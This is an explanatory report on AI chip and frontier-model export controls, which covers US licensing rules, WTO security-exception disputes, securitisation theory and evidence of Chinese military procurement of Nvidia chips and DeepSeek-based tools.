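# How states define security interests in AI chips, computing power and frontier models

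## Chips, cloud services and models, and the law that controls their export

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on specialised chips, and a handful of companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands supply nearly everything that goes into them. Since October 2022 the US government has used its place in that supply chain to decide who may have the best chips. It later extended its controls to chip memory, to computing power that customers rent from abroad and, for eighteen days in June 2026, to the use of two commercial AI models. Officials cite national security as the reason. China, the European Union and states that buy all their AI hardware from others also cite security in their chip and model policies, though they often want protection from different threats.

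"Compute" means computing power for training or running AI models, and a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers train a model by adjusting the numbers inside it, called model weights, which often number many billions. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own hardware.

Governments have mostly tried to control compute rather than training data or algorithms. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, repeats the usual explanation that compute is detectable, because training takes a physical site that draws a great deal of power; excludable, because a state can keep chips from a buyer; and quantifiable, because engineers can count operations. Ansari cautions that export controls rely on someone being able to check where chips are and who uses them after the sale, but provide no means of checking.

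### From a chip design to a paid subscription

Many AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which engineers first developed to draw images and which also suit the matrix multiplications at the core of AI. Nvidia, a Californian company, dominates their design. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) puts Nvidia's market value at $4.5 trillion in early 2026 and finds that its American rivals AMD and Intel have narrowed the performance gap without seriously threatening its position. Huawei is the best-known Chinese designer. The paper puts the production capacity of Chinese companies like Huawei at 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and cites a forecast of 2.2% for 2027.

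To turn a chip design into silicon, a factory uses light to project the circuit pattern onto a wafer, layer after layer, in a process called lithography. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells EUV machines. This makes EUV lithography the clearest chokepoint in the chain, meaning a stage with so few suppliers that a state with power over them can cut others off. American firms such as Applied Materials and Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron lead in much of the other factory equipment.

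Nvidia owns no chip factories. It sends its designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes Nvidia's leading AI chips, using processes tailored to Nvidia's products. TSMC's nearest competitors are Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, has no access to ASML's EUV machines.

A processor also needs fast access to data, which it gets from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all advanced HBM. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the 16-bit computing speed of Nvidia's data-center chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took 3.3 to 3.4 years to double. Chinese manufacturers already make HBM2, an eight-year-old standard, and have announced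 plans to ship the later HBM3 by 2026.

Packaging joins processor and memory into one unit. It has become more important because the biggest chips have reached the largest area that lithography can print in one piece. Nvidia has combined multiple pieces of silicon in each processor since its Blackwell generation of 2024. TSMC does much of this packaging itself. The largest independent packaging companies are ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States.

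The finished chips go into servers, and the servers into data centers. A common server holds eight H100s, the 2022 Nvidia chip still used as a standard of comparison, and one of Nvidia's newer racks holds 72 GPUs. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta own much of the world's large-scale capacity, but a buyer with money, land and electricity can enter this stage far more easily than the earlier ones. In Southeast Asia, for example, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the ten largest importers of advanced American AI chips as the United States tightened its controls on China, according to the National Law Review (2026).

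Many users of computing power rent time on chips from cloud companies, the largest of which are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, instead of buying their own. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this kind of remote access as using the power of chips in another company's data center without receiving any hardware, software or technology. Export control law does not easily fit this arrangement because it developed around shipments.

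Training produces a model, a set of weights that anyone can copy like any other file. The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google develop the strongest public models. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek develop the best of those whose weights anyone may download. The American leaders mostly keep their weights private and sell access over a network. A customer sends a request, the developer's computers run the model, and only the answer is sent back. The developer can therefore cut off a customer at any time, which it could not do if it had already released the weights. Such services can have very many users. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reported that in June 2026 Anthropic described its Fable 5 model as in use by hundreds of millions of people.

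### Lists and licences

An export control is a legal requirement to get government permission before sending a listed item, or releasing listed technology, to a foreign destination or person. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses. It does this through the Export Administration Regulations, and its current authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS tends to issue an "interim final rule", which takes effect at once or within weeks, and invite comments afterwards.

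The system centres on a control list, in which each entry has a number, a technical description and a set of destinations. Entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. BIS sorts destinations into country groups. The most important here is D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo: China, Russia, Iran and 19 others. Sending a listed chip to a listed destination requires a licence unless an exception applies. Since October 2023 the chip controls have also taken the recipient's ownership into account, so a company in Singapore with a parent in Beijing counts as Chinese for this purpose.

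In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added entry 4E091 to its export control list to cover the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The entry was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which set worldwide licensing for AI chips. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it removed the entry in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

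Whether a licence requirement amounts to a ban depends on the policy officials use to review applications. A presumption of denial means they refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve, while case-by-case review starts without that presumption. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set a presumption of denial for advanced chips going to D:5 countries and Macau, and a presumption of approval for most other destinations that needed a licence.

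The policy for reviewing licence applications can decide whether a trade exists. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau, mainly Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The chips stayed on the list and sellers still needed licences, but they could now hope to get them if they met the conditions in the bureau's *News and Updates* (2026): the sale must not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must have tested the product.

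### How the law measures a chip

To list "advanced" chips, regulators need a number that separates them from ordinary ones. The US number is total processing performance, or TPP:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation**

MacTOPS is the peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size, in bits, of the larger input to the multiplication. If a chip has several processing units, their scores are added together.

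Take the H100. The National Law Review gives its TPP as 15,832. With 16-bit numbers, that corresponds to a peak of 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, or 989.5 trillion operations by the industry's way of counting:

2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832

The formula includes bit length because chips usually run faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and a raw count of operations would make the same chip look twice as powerful at half the precision. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security, a chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. When a chip supports several bit lengths, its highest score counts.

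The figure of 4,800 in that example is also the main legal threshold, and the H100's score is more than three times that. In October 2022 the control applied only if a chip could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia slowed that connection and sold China the A800 and H800, which Del Sozzo and colleagues describe as basically the same as the restricted A100 and H100. A year later BIS dropped the connection test and added "performance density", which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. Since then a data-center chip with a TPP of only 1,600 comes under the strictest part of the entry if its density reaches 5.92, which at that TPP means about 270 square millimetres of silicon or less. The density test is aimed at small, dense chips that a buyer could wire together in large numbers. A second, lower tier covers some slower chips.

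BIS measures a whole installation by its aggregate TPP, the sum of the scores of all its chips. Its November 2026 rule on rented computing uses a threshold of 12,000,000, which the National Law Review converts into 758 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers.

### Buyers, foreign factories and foreign staff

Several legal tools extend the controls beyond direct exports of listed items from the United States. The Entity List names companies and other organisations to which exporters may not send specified goods without a licence, often including goods that would not otherwise need one. The Bureau of Industry and Security generally applies a presumption of denial to these licence applications. In one recent case, Applied Materials shipped about $126 million worth of chipmaking equipment to a Chinese company on the Entity List in 2021 and 2022, through its subsidiary in South Korea. In February 2026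 it agreed to pay about $252 million, which is twice the value of the goods and the most that the statute allows.

A listed company can get around the restrictions by setting up a subsidiary under a new name. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions automatically to any company at least half owned by listed entities. It then suspended the extension from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

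American law would not ordinarily have much to do with a chip that travels from Taiwan to Malaysia. The foreign direct product rule changes that. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* contain a version for advanced computing, and it works in steps:

1. Is the foreign item the direct product of specified US technology or software, or does it come from a factory with essential equipment that is?
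2. Is the item itself on the list, for example under 3A090?
3. Is it going to a destination, or to a company, that the rule covers?

If all three answers are yes, the regulations apply to the chip, and the seller must work out whether the sale needs a licence. The first answer is almost always yes, because advanced chip factories everywhere rely on American tools or design software. The third question also rules out fewer cases than it used to, because the version now in force covers destinations worldwide, as Morrison Foerster notes. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added more rules of this type to make it harder for certain destinations and companies to produce advanced chips, and it also added controls on HBM.

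Foreign companies face penalties for violating US export controls. In June 2026 the German manufacturer Bosch settled with the Bureau of Industry and Security, with a penalty of about $36 million, over about $72 million worth of sensors and automotive software that it had sent to Huawei from outside the United States. The sensors were of a kind common in phones and cars.

A licence requirement can also depend on who does the work or who receives the technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence for some work by "US persons" that supports the development or production of certain chips in China. Under the bureau's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export". An employer may therefore need a licence before a foreign engineer can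 open a restricted design file in a Californian office. The rule does not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents, as the bureau's *Deemed exports* explains.

A licence requirement can also depend on what the buyer will do with the goods. These end-use controls apply when the exporter has "knowledge" of the restricted use. Under these rules, knowledge includes awareness that the use is highly probable, so an exporter who avoids asking about the use may still be liable.

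The quickest tool is the "is informed" letter, in which BIS or its parent, the Commerce Department, tells a particular company that specified exports now need a licence. Officials do not have to amend the list or invite public comment first. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent such a letter to Anthropic about its Fable and Mythos models. It covered exports "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted by Business Standard. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it a novel step to treat access to a model as an export. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The directive ended on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

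### Main US measures, 2022–2026

| Date | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment for China | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| October 2023 | New chip thresholds based on TPP and performance density; more destinations | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment; new foreign direct product rules | Bureau of Industry and Security |
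| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide licensing for AI chips and a control on some model weights | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| May 2025 | Announcement that BIS will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Morrison Foerster |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips going to China | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| June 2026 | Directive to Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models; in force 12–30 June | Digital Policy Alert |
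| November 2026 | Remote Access Rule: licences for chips in data centers that rent large amounts of compute to companies from China and other D:5 countries; formal end of the AI Diffusion Rule | Morrison Foerster |

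## What makes an interest a security interest

A security interest is a state's interest in protecting its territory, population and public order from serious harm. One asset can serve several kinds of interest. A naval shipyard's wages and export orders, for example, are an economic interest, while its capacity to repair warships during a war is a security interest. If the government forbids the yard to service the ships of a regime that jails its opponents, it is pursuing a foreign policy interest, because it wants to change or condemn another state's conduct and faces no attack itself. If all the yard's engines come from one foreign supplier, officials will speak of "economic security". This means protection against harm that reaches a country through its trade, such as a cut-off of supplies, pressure from the government that controls those supplies, or the loss of sensitive technology.

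Economic security is the loosest of these terms. It can describe a plan to keep submarines running through a blockade or a plan to keep a struggling engine maker in business. The choice of label matters because citing a security reason rather than an economic one often gives a government additional legal powers and exempts it from some legal duties.

### The legal wordings

Congress set out grounds for US export controls in the policy statement of the Export Control Reform Act (50 U.S.C. § 4811). One ground is that an item would make a "significant contribution to the military potential" of another country, to the detriment of US national security. Another is that a control would significantly further US foreign policy. Congress also listed purposes for the controls, including stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction, preventing attacks on critical infrastructure, preserving American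 military superiority, strengthening the defence industry and protecting human rights.

The same section also makes leadership in science, engineering and manufacturing a requirement of national security. A rule that kept an American chip designer ahead of a Chinese one in the civilian market could therefore serve this purpose even if no army used the chips. But Congress added that leadership depends on American companies being competitive abroad, and it told officials to keep evaluating how controls affect them. Officials must also consider the impact on the US economy and restrict exports no more than necessary. They can cite the statute to justify stopping chip sales to China, and a company that loses customers as a result can cite it to object.

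The heading of an AI chip rule is a poor guide to the interest behind it. When the Bureau of Industry and Security moved Nvidia's H200 to case-by-case review in January 2026, it amended section 742.6 of the regulations, "Regional stability". The general test in that section is whether an export could upset a region's military balance, contrary to US foreign policy interests. Controls on "national security" grounds have their own section, 742.4. Yet the bureau explained the H200 change by the need to maintain American technological superiority, and it capped shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to customers in the United States.

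European Union law has a narrow category of security interest and a wider one. The narrow one is in Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which allows a member state to keep information secret to protect its essential security interests. The state may also take the measures it considers necessary to protect those interests in the production of and trade in arms, munitions and war material, provided the measures do not distort competition in civilian goods. A 1958 list sets out the military products covered, and ordinary commercial AI chips fall outside it. In *Commission v Finland* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that a state cannot depart from the treaty merely by referring to its security interests.

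"Public security" is a broader ground. Member states may restrict imports and exports on this ground under Article 36 TFEU, and the EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods lets them use it to control items not on the common list. In *Campus Oil* (1984), the court allowed Ireland to make importers of petroleum products buy part of their supply from a state-owned refinery. The judges reasoned that a country without these products could not keep its institutions and essential services running, so a loss of supply could threaten its security. They would not have accepted a purely economic aim. Officials today would probably describe the case as a matter of economic security.

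At world level the main text is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty on trade in goods that the World Trade Organization (WTO) now administers. It prohibits most export restrictions. Article XXI, which Weiler, Arato and colleagues (2025), in *International Trade Law Through the Cases*, reprint in full, is the security exception. A member may take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action

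- relates to fissionable materials, the fuel of nuclear weapons and reactors;
- relates to the arms trade, or to trade in other goods that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment; or
- is "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

Members may also withhold information and carry out their duties under the United Nations Charter. The WTO agreements on services and intellectual property have nearly identical exceptions.

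### Who decides

The words "which it considers" leave something to the judgement of the state that invokes Article XXI, and WTO members disagree about how much. The first WTO panel (a first-instance tribunal) to interpret the article did so in 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory on their way to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. It offered no defence under the ordinary trade rules and argued that once a state invokes Article XXI, a panel can only note that it has done so. Among the third parties, the United States supported this conclusion, while China argued that the panel could review the matter but should be extremely cautious.

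The panel rejected Russia's reading. The three groups in the article limit a state's discretion, it reasoned, and they would limit nothing if the state alone decided whether its action fell within them. The panel also cited the negotiations of 1947, when the American delegate, whose government had drafted the text, warned that an exception for any measure relating to security "would permit anything under the sun". It then divided the decision between the panel and the state:

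1. A panel decides whether the circumstances exist. War is the clearest emergency. Latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state can also qualify, but ordinary political and economic quarrels do not.
2. The state defines its own essential security interests, in good faith. It may not take a trade interest and relabel it. The further the emergency is from armed conflict, the more precisely the state must explain what it is protecting.
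3. A panel checks that the measure could plausibly protect those interests.
4. The state decides whether the measure is necessary.

Russia won on this test. The United Nations General Assembly had recognised that the situation involved armed conflict, and the transit bans were not too remote from that conflict to be plausible security measures. Russia had said very little about the interests at stake, but the panel found this "minimally satisfactory" because the situation was so close to war. Neither side appealed. Russia had denied that the panel could review its measures, but it welcomed the ruling as well-balanced.

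The United States lost a WTO dispute with China over its steel and aluminium duties in December 2022. President Donald Trump had imposed the duties, 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, in March 2018 under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows limits on imports that threaten national security. Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye also complained. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports on the U.S. Section 232* (2022) reports that the United States cited the world's excess steel capacity as an emergency in international relations. In the China case, the panel (WTO, 2022) concluded that the evidence did not establish such an emergency and that Article XXI did not justify the duties. It recommended that the United States bring them into line with its obligations.

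American lawyers insisted throughout that the question was not for a panel to decide, but in their closing statements they argued that an emergency existed. *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2023) calls this inconsistency curious. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2022) rejected the rulings the day they were released and said the duties would stay.

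The United States replied more fully the next month in USTR's *Statements by the United States at the Meeting of the WTO Dispute* (2023). It argued that a trade organisation has no authority to second-guess a government on security, and that the panels would make states wait until irreparable damage had occurred. A country hurt by another's security measure could still bring a "non-violation" claim, in which it seeks compensation for lost trade benefits without a finding that the measure was illegal.

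The complaint about waiting has some merit. Controls on weapons technology have to start years before a war to do any good, but by USTR's account another 2022 panel, on the labelling of goods from Hong Kong, required a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations between states. The *Russia* panel's definition of an emergency is easier to defend here because it includes latent conflict and heightened tension.

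The United States' historical argument is weaker. USTR said that the country had held its position for over 70 years. Johnson, in *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings*, calls that "at best, a self-serving reinterpretation of history". The 1947 record supports him on the need for limits, though the American delegate also said that no one could deny a state at war the right to determine its own security interests. The United States also has not objected every time a panel addressed the subject. In August 2023 it welcomed a ruling that recognised the US steel duties as security measures and ruled against China's retaliation (USTR 2023).

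The 2022 rulings have had no legal effect. The United States appealed them to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has too few judges to hear cases because the first Trump administration blocked appointments (Taipei Times, 2021). Monicken (2023) describes this as appealing "into the void".

The United States has since tried to change the rule itself. USTR (2025) argued that only a member can decide what its security interests are, whether they are essential and what it must do to protect them, and that the WTO has no authority over economic security either. The United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) then asked members to adopt an official interpretation of Article XXI. Under the proposal, each state would also decide for itself whether a war or emergency exists, and a panel could only note that the state had invoked the exception. The Biden administration made a similar proposal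 in December 2024 but stressed non-violation claims as the remedy for injured countries. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) says it is unclear whether the Trump administration still accepts that remedy. Without it, an injured country would have no legal recourse at the WTO. American officials say that many members have shared their view over the decades, but *The conundrum of the essential security exception* describes the United States as largely alone in it.

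China challenged the US chip controls at the WTO on 12 December 2022, three days after the steel rulings. Its commerce ministry said the controls threatened the stability of global supply chains, according to the Inquirer's *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs*. The case, DS615, includes claims under the GATT rules on equal treatment and export restrictions and under the agreements on services, investment measures and intellectual property. China's request opened consultations, which must come before a panel. The US ambassador agreed to let Taiwan join them but repeated that WTO dispute settlement cannot review national security (Pagán, 2023). USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* still lists the case as "pending", and its last entries date from February 2023.

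No panel has tested AI chip controls against Article XXI. If one did, the United States would probably have a better argument under the military supply clause than under the emergency clause, which would require its rivalry with China to amount to more than political and economic conflict. Even under the military supply clause, it would have to show a link between the armed forces and chips that mostly go to commercial buyers.

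### How an issue becomes a security issue

Judges enter only after a government has made a security claim. Securitisation theory is about how such a claim gains its power in the first place. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, scholars of international relations, developed it in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They treat security as something people do with words, in a sequence:

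1. A speaker, usually a leader or an official, names something that must survive, such as the state or the nation. The theory's term for it is the "referent object".
2. The speaker presents a danger as an existential threat to that object, too urgent for normal politics.
3. An audience accepts the claim. This may be a parliament, the public or a circle of officials. If no audience accepts it, the speaker has made only a "securitising move".
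4. The speaker can now break rules that would otherwise apply, for example by acting in secret or stopping lawful trade.

Persuading an audience that a threat justifies exceptional treatment is easier for a speaker who has official authority or who warns of a danger the audience already associates with harm. Buzan and his co-authors add that the exceptional treatment can become permanent, as it has in US export control. Congress exempted export control rules from the public notice and comment that US agencies must normally provide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's H200 rule took effect the day it was published in January, and officials did not have to persuade anyone then that an emergency existed.

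RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 essay from a British defence think tank, applies the theory to AI models. Its evidence includes that month's directive to Anthropic and a White House order that gives the US government voluntary first access to models that meet a classified threshold. It also notes that government institutes in Britain and the United States that once tested AI "safety" now work on "security". The essay mainly objects that a small group now decides who may use a model, on terms that outsiders cannot see. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to a model, but its powers are set out publicly in the AI Act. RUSI also worries that attention to frontier models distracts from ordinary defences such as secure logins and protection against phishing.

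RUSI concedes that frontier AI warrants security attention in some respects, which points to the standard objection to securitization theory, that some threats are real whether or not anyone names them. A missile will kill people even if no minister has given a speech about it, and ministers can also give frightening speeches about threats that don't exist. Thierry Balzacq made a version of this argument in *The Three Faces of Securitization* (2005), where he described "brute threats" that do not depend on language. Defenders of the theory can answer that it explains how governments obtain exceptional powers, which one can study without denying any danger. That seems right, but the theory still can't help a legislator decide whether a particular threat is real, because that requires looking at the evidence for the harm.

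### Five questions for any claimed interest

The legal tests and the theory suggest five plain questions:

1. What harm does the government fear? The *Russia* panel tied essential security to territory, population and public order, so lost sales alone would not be enough.
2. Who would suffer it? This is the referent object in plain words. "The nation" may turn out to mean its soldiers, its hospitals or a few companies.
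3. Who would cause it? A control aimed at one state's army needs a different design from one aimed at criminals or at an accident.
4. By what path would it happen? Each step from the traded item to the harm should be at least plausible, and the control should interrupt one of them.
5. What result would show that the control works? The WTO panels leave necessity to the state, so a useless measure can pass their test. Congress does require officials to keep evaluating one effect of export controls, the effect on American leadership.

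The American steel duties are a good test case because the Commerce Department explained its reasoning in a report, which it sent to the president in January 2018 and published the next month. Raja (2022), in *Trade*, summarises that reasoning from the panel reports. The harm the department identified was the loss of steelmaking capacity that the country would need for defence and critical infrastructure in a national emergency. This is a recognisable security concern because closed mills cannot reopen quickly.

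It is less clear who would suffer. The department wrote about national defence, but much of its evidence concerned the steel industry's prices, jobs and profits, and it treated a weaker economy as a security threat in itself. Defence Secretary James Mattis told the department in early 2018 that the military needed only about 3% of US steel production. The security case therefore depended heavily on civilian infrastructure and the industry's general health.

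The department named global excess capacity, led by China, as the cause. The duties also applied to allies. Canada and Mexico received exemptions and then lost them for a time, while Argentina, Australia, Brazil and South Korea obtained exemptions of their own. Steel from Türkiye, a NATO member, was subject to a 50% duty for a period. The argument that cheap Chinese steel pushes other countries' steel into the American market can support broad duties, but it does not explain why rates and exemptions varied so much among friendly countries.

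The department argued that imports lowered prices, that lower prices closed mills, and that closed mills would lead to a shortage in an emergency. The early steps are plausible, and the department could cite closures and falling employment. The last step is weak because it assumes that the remaining American mills could not meet urgent needs and that Canada and other allies would not sell enough to fill the gap.

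The department set a target, which many security measures lack. It wanted American mills to run at about 80% of capacity. Officials could measure that, but mills could reach it by making beams for shopping centres, even if armour plate was in short supply. If the aim was to preserve particular mills for wartime, a subsidy to those mills would have been more direct and would not have raised the price of steel for carmakers and builders across the country.

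## The military argument for denying chips

The first American controls on AI chips came with a more definite account of harm than the steel duties did. Officials feared what China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), would do with the chips. They explained this in rule texts published between October 2022 and January 2025, and the argument comes down to three premises:

1. Advanced chips train and run AI models that armies and intelligence services can use. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China was already using advanced computing to improve "the speed and accuracy of its military decision making", and to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles.
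2. In China, sellers and officials cannot reliably separate civil buyers from military ones. The 2022 text attributes this to "military-civil fusion", a Chinese policy of drawing the two sectors together.
3. Denying chips to the whole country therefore slows its weapons, intelligence and surveillance programmes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) described its target as exports that "would advance China's military modernization and surveillance efforts".

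The claims grew stronger over time. In 2022, officials wrote that the chips improved weapons calculations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) called them "necessary" for AI-assisted weapons and military planning.

Surveillance fits the military argument less well than weapons do. A camera network in Xinjiang threatens the people who live there but not American territory or soldiers, so stopping it is a foreign policy interest rather than a military one. The 2022 text lists human rights among the foreign policy reasons for refusing a licence.

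### What the PLA tries to buy

The PLA publishes many of its requests for bids, partly to reach companies that have never worked for it. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have collected thousands of these requests. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. They identified the requests with keyword searches and a language model, which also translated them, and then read many by hand.

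The PLA requested software to control more than 80 aircraft at once, detect American ships and submarines, interfere with satellite signals and make deepfakes. Most of the budgets were fairly small, many deadlines were only three to six months away, and none of the requests was for a major weapons system. These details suggest that the PLA was running many experiments. As Probasco and colleagues acknowledge, a request does not show whether anyone delivered a working product.

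McFaul and Bresnick write in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that American chips can reach such projects in two ways. The PLA can get the chips itself, or it can use a model that a Chinese company trained on them.

McFaul and Bresnick found PLA requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek, a speech-recognition company. In August 2025 one unit wanted a DeepSeek-based system for translation, flight path analysis and image comparison. Another request was for DeepSeek software to command a group of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui Province wanted a practice range for cyber operations that could use DeepSeek for "intelligent attack". The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents in six months of 2025 that called for DeepSeek-based tools. The state arms maker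 Norinco unveiled a combat-support vehicle that runs on DeepSeek, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in Tom's Hardware's *China's autonomous military combat drone powered by DeepSeek highlights Nvidia reliance*.

These findings link the PLA more firmly to the models than to the companies that develop them. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so a defence contractor can download them without telling the company. McFaul and Bresnick note that Chinese developers trained many of these models, including DeepSeek's, on chips designed in the United States. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* cites the research group Epoch AI, which found that developers had used Western hardware for over 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024.

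The largest study of the PLA's chip purchases is *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) by WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. It covers more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, of which more than 540 name a particular chip model. Nvidia's A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. The buyers included the Rocket Force, the Air Force and the Cyberspace Force. One Cyberspace Force unit wanted A100-class servers that could run hashcat, a password-cracking program.

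The records behind the WireScreen report show that suppliers agreed to provide chips to the Chinese military. They do not document delivery, as The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) points out. John Costello, who wrote the WireScreen report, nevertheless told the newspaper that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. The records make this very probable but do not prove it.

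There is better evidence of completed purchases by universities that work for the military. Baptista, a Reuters reporter, found notices in which Beihang University said it had bought a workstation with four A100s and Harbin Institute of Technology said it had bought a system with eight. Both universities are on the US Entity List. In September 2026 the cybersecurity school of a third listed university, Northwestern Polytechnical, bought two H200s, according to AFP's *Chinese university bought advanced Nvidia chips despite US curbs*. The university bought two more from a local supplier in October, according to Reuters' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*.

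### Whether sellers can tell soldiers from civilians

Chinese governments have tried for decades to make their civilian and defence industries help each other. Under a 1978 policy of Deng Xiaoping's, state arms makers began producing civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made it a central part of defence policy. Military-civil fusion opens defence contracts to civilian companies and encourages the transfer of their technology to the PLA. Officials now use the term less often in public, but their aims seem unchanged.

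To identify the PLA's suppliers, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, analysed 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. They found 1,560 winners and looked closely at the 338 with at least two contracts. Of these, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership, and together they won 764 contracts, more than state-owned firms or research institutions. iFlytek Digital, a former iFlytek subsidiary whose later owners included iFlytek executives, won 20. Tsinghua University, which is not a military institution, won seven, including one for software to generate false targets for drones.

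Eleven of the fifteen biggest contract winners still came from the older defence establishment of state-owned firms and research institutions with defence ties. McFaul and colleagues also say it is unclear whether the fusion policy caused the spread to new suppliers. Their sample leaves out classified contracts, and some of the "private" companies almost certainly have hidden links to the state.

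A blacklist of traditional arms makers would miss many of the PLA's suppliers, and most of the newer suppliers face no US sanctions. But the figures do not show that an ordinary Chinese company is likely to pass chips to the army. The 1,560 winners are a very small part of Chinese business, and the PLA named them in public. American officials could add most of them to the Entity List.

Concealment is a harder problem for a blacklist. The best-documented case involves Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company that makes software and hardware for designing chips. In February 2015, American officials put China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which answers to the Central Military Commission, on the Entity List because they believed its supercomputers supported simulations of nuclear explosions. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept selling to NUDT, which bought under the alias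 Central South CAD Center.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025) lists 56 violations over five years, on exports worth $45.3 million. It lists two more after Cadence let Phytium, a chip company linked to China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), take over the contracts. In July 2025 Cadence accepted the civil penalty and agreed to plead guilty to a criminal charge. BIS and the Justice Department each credited part of the other's fine, so Cadence's total was a little over $140 million.

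The Cadence case is better evidence for strict enforcement than for the second premise, that nobody can tell the buyers apart, because honest staff could have stopped these sales. NUDT evaded the blacklist for five years by using an alias, which seems to confirm the premise, but some of Cadence's own staff knew who the customer was. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, the subsidiary's employees installed equipment on NUDT's campus. The head of sales in China told colleagues to write the university's name only in Chinese characters because the subject was "too sensitive".

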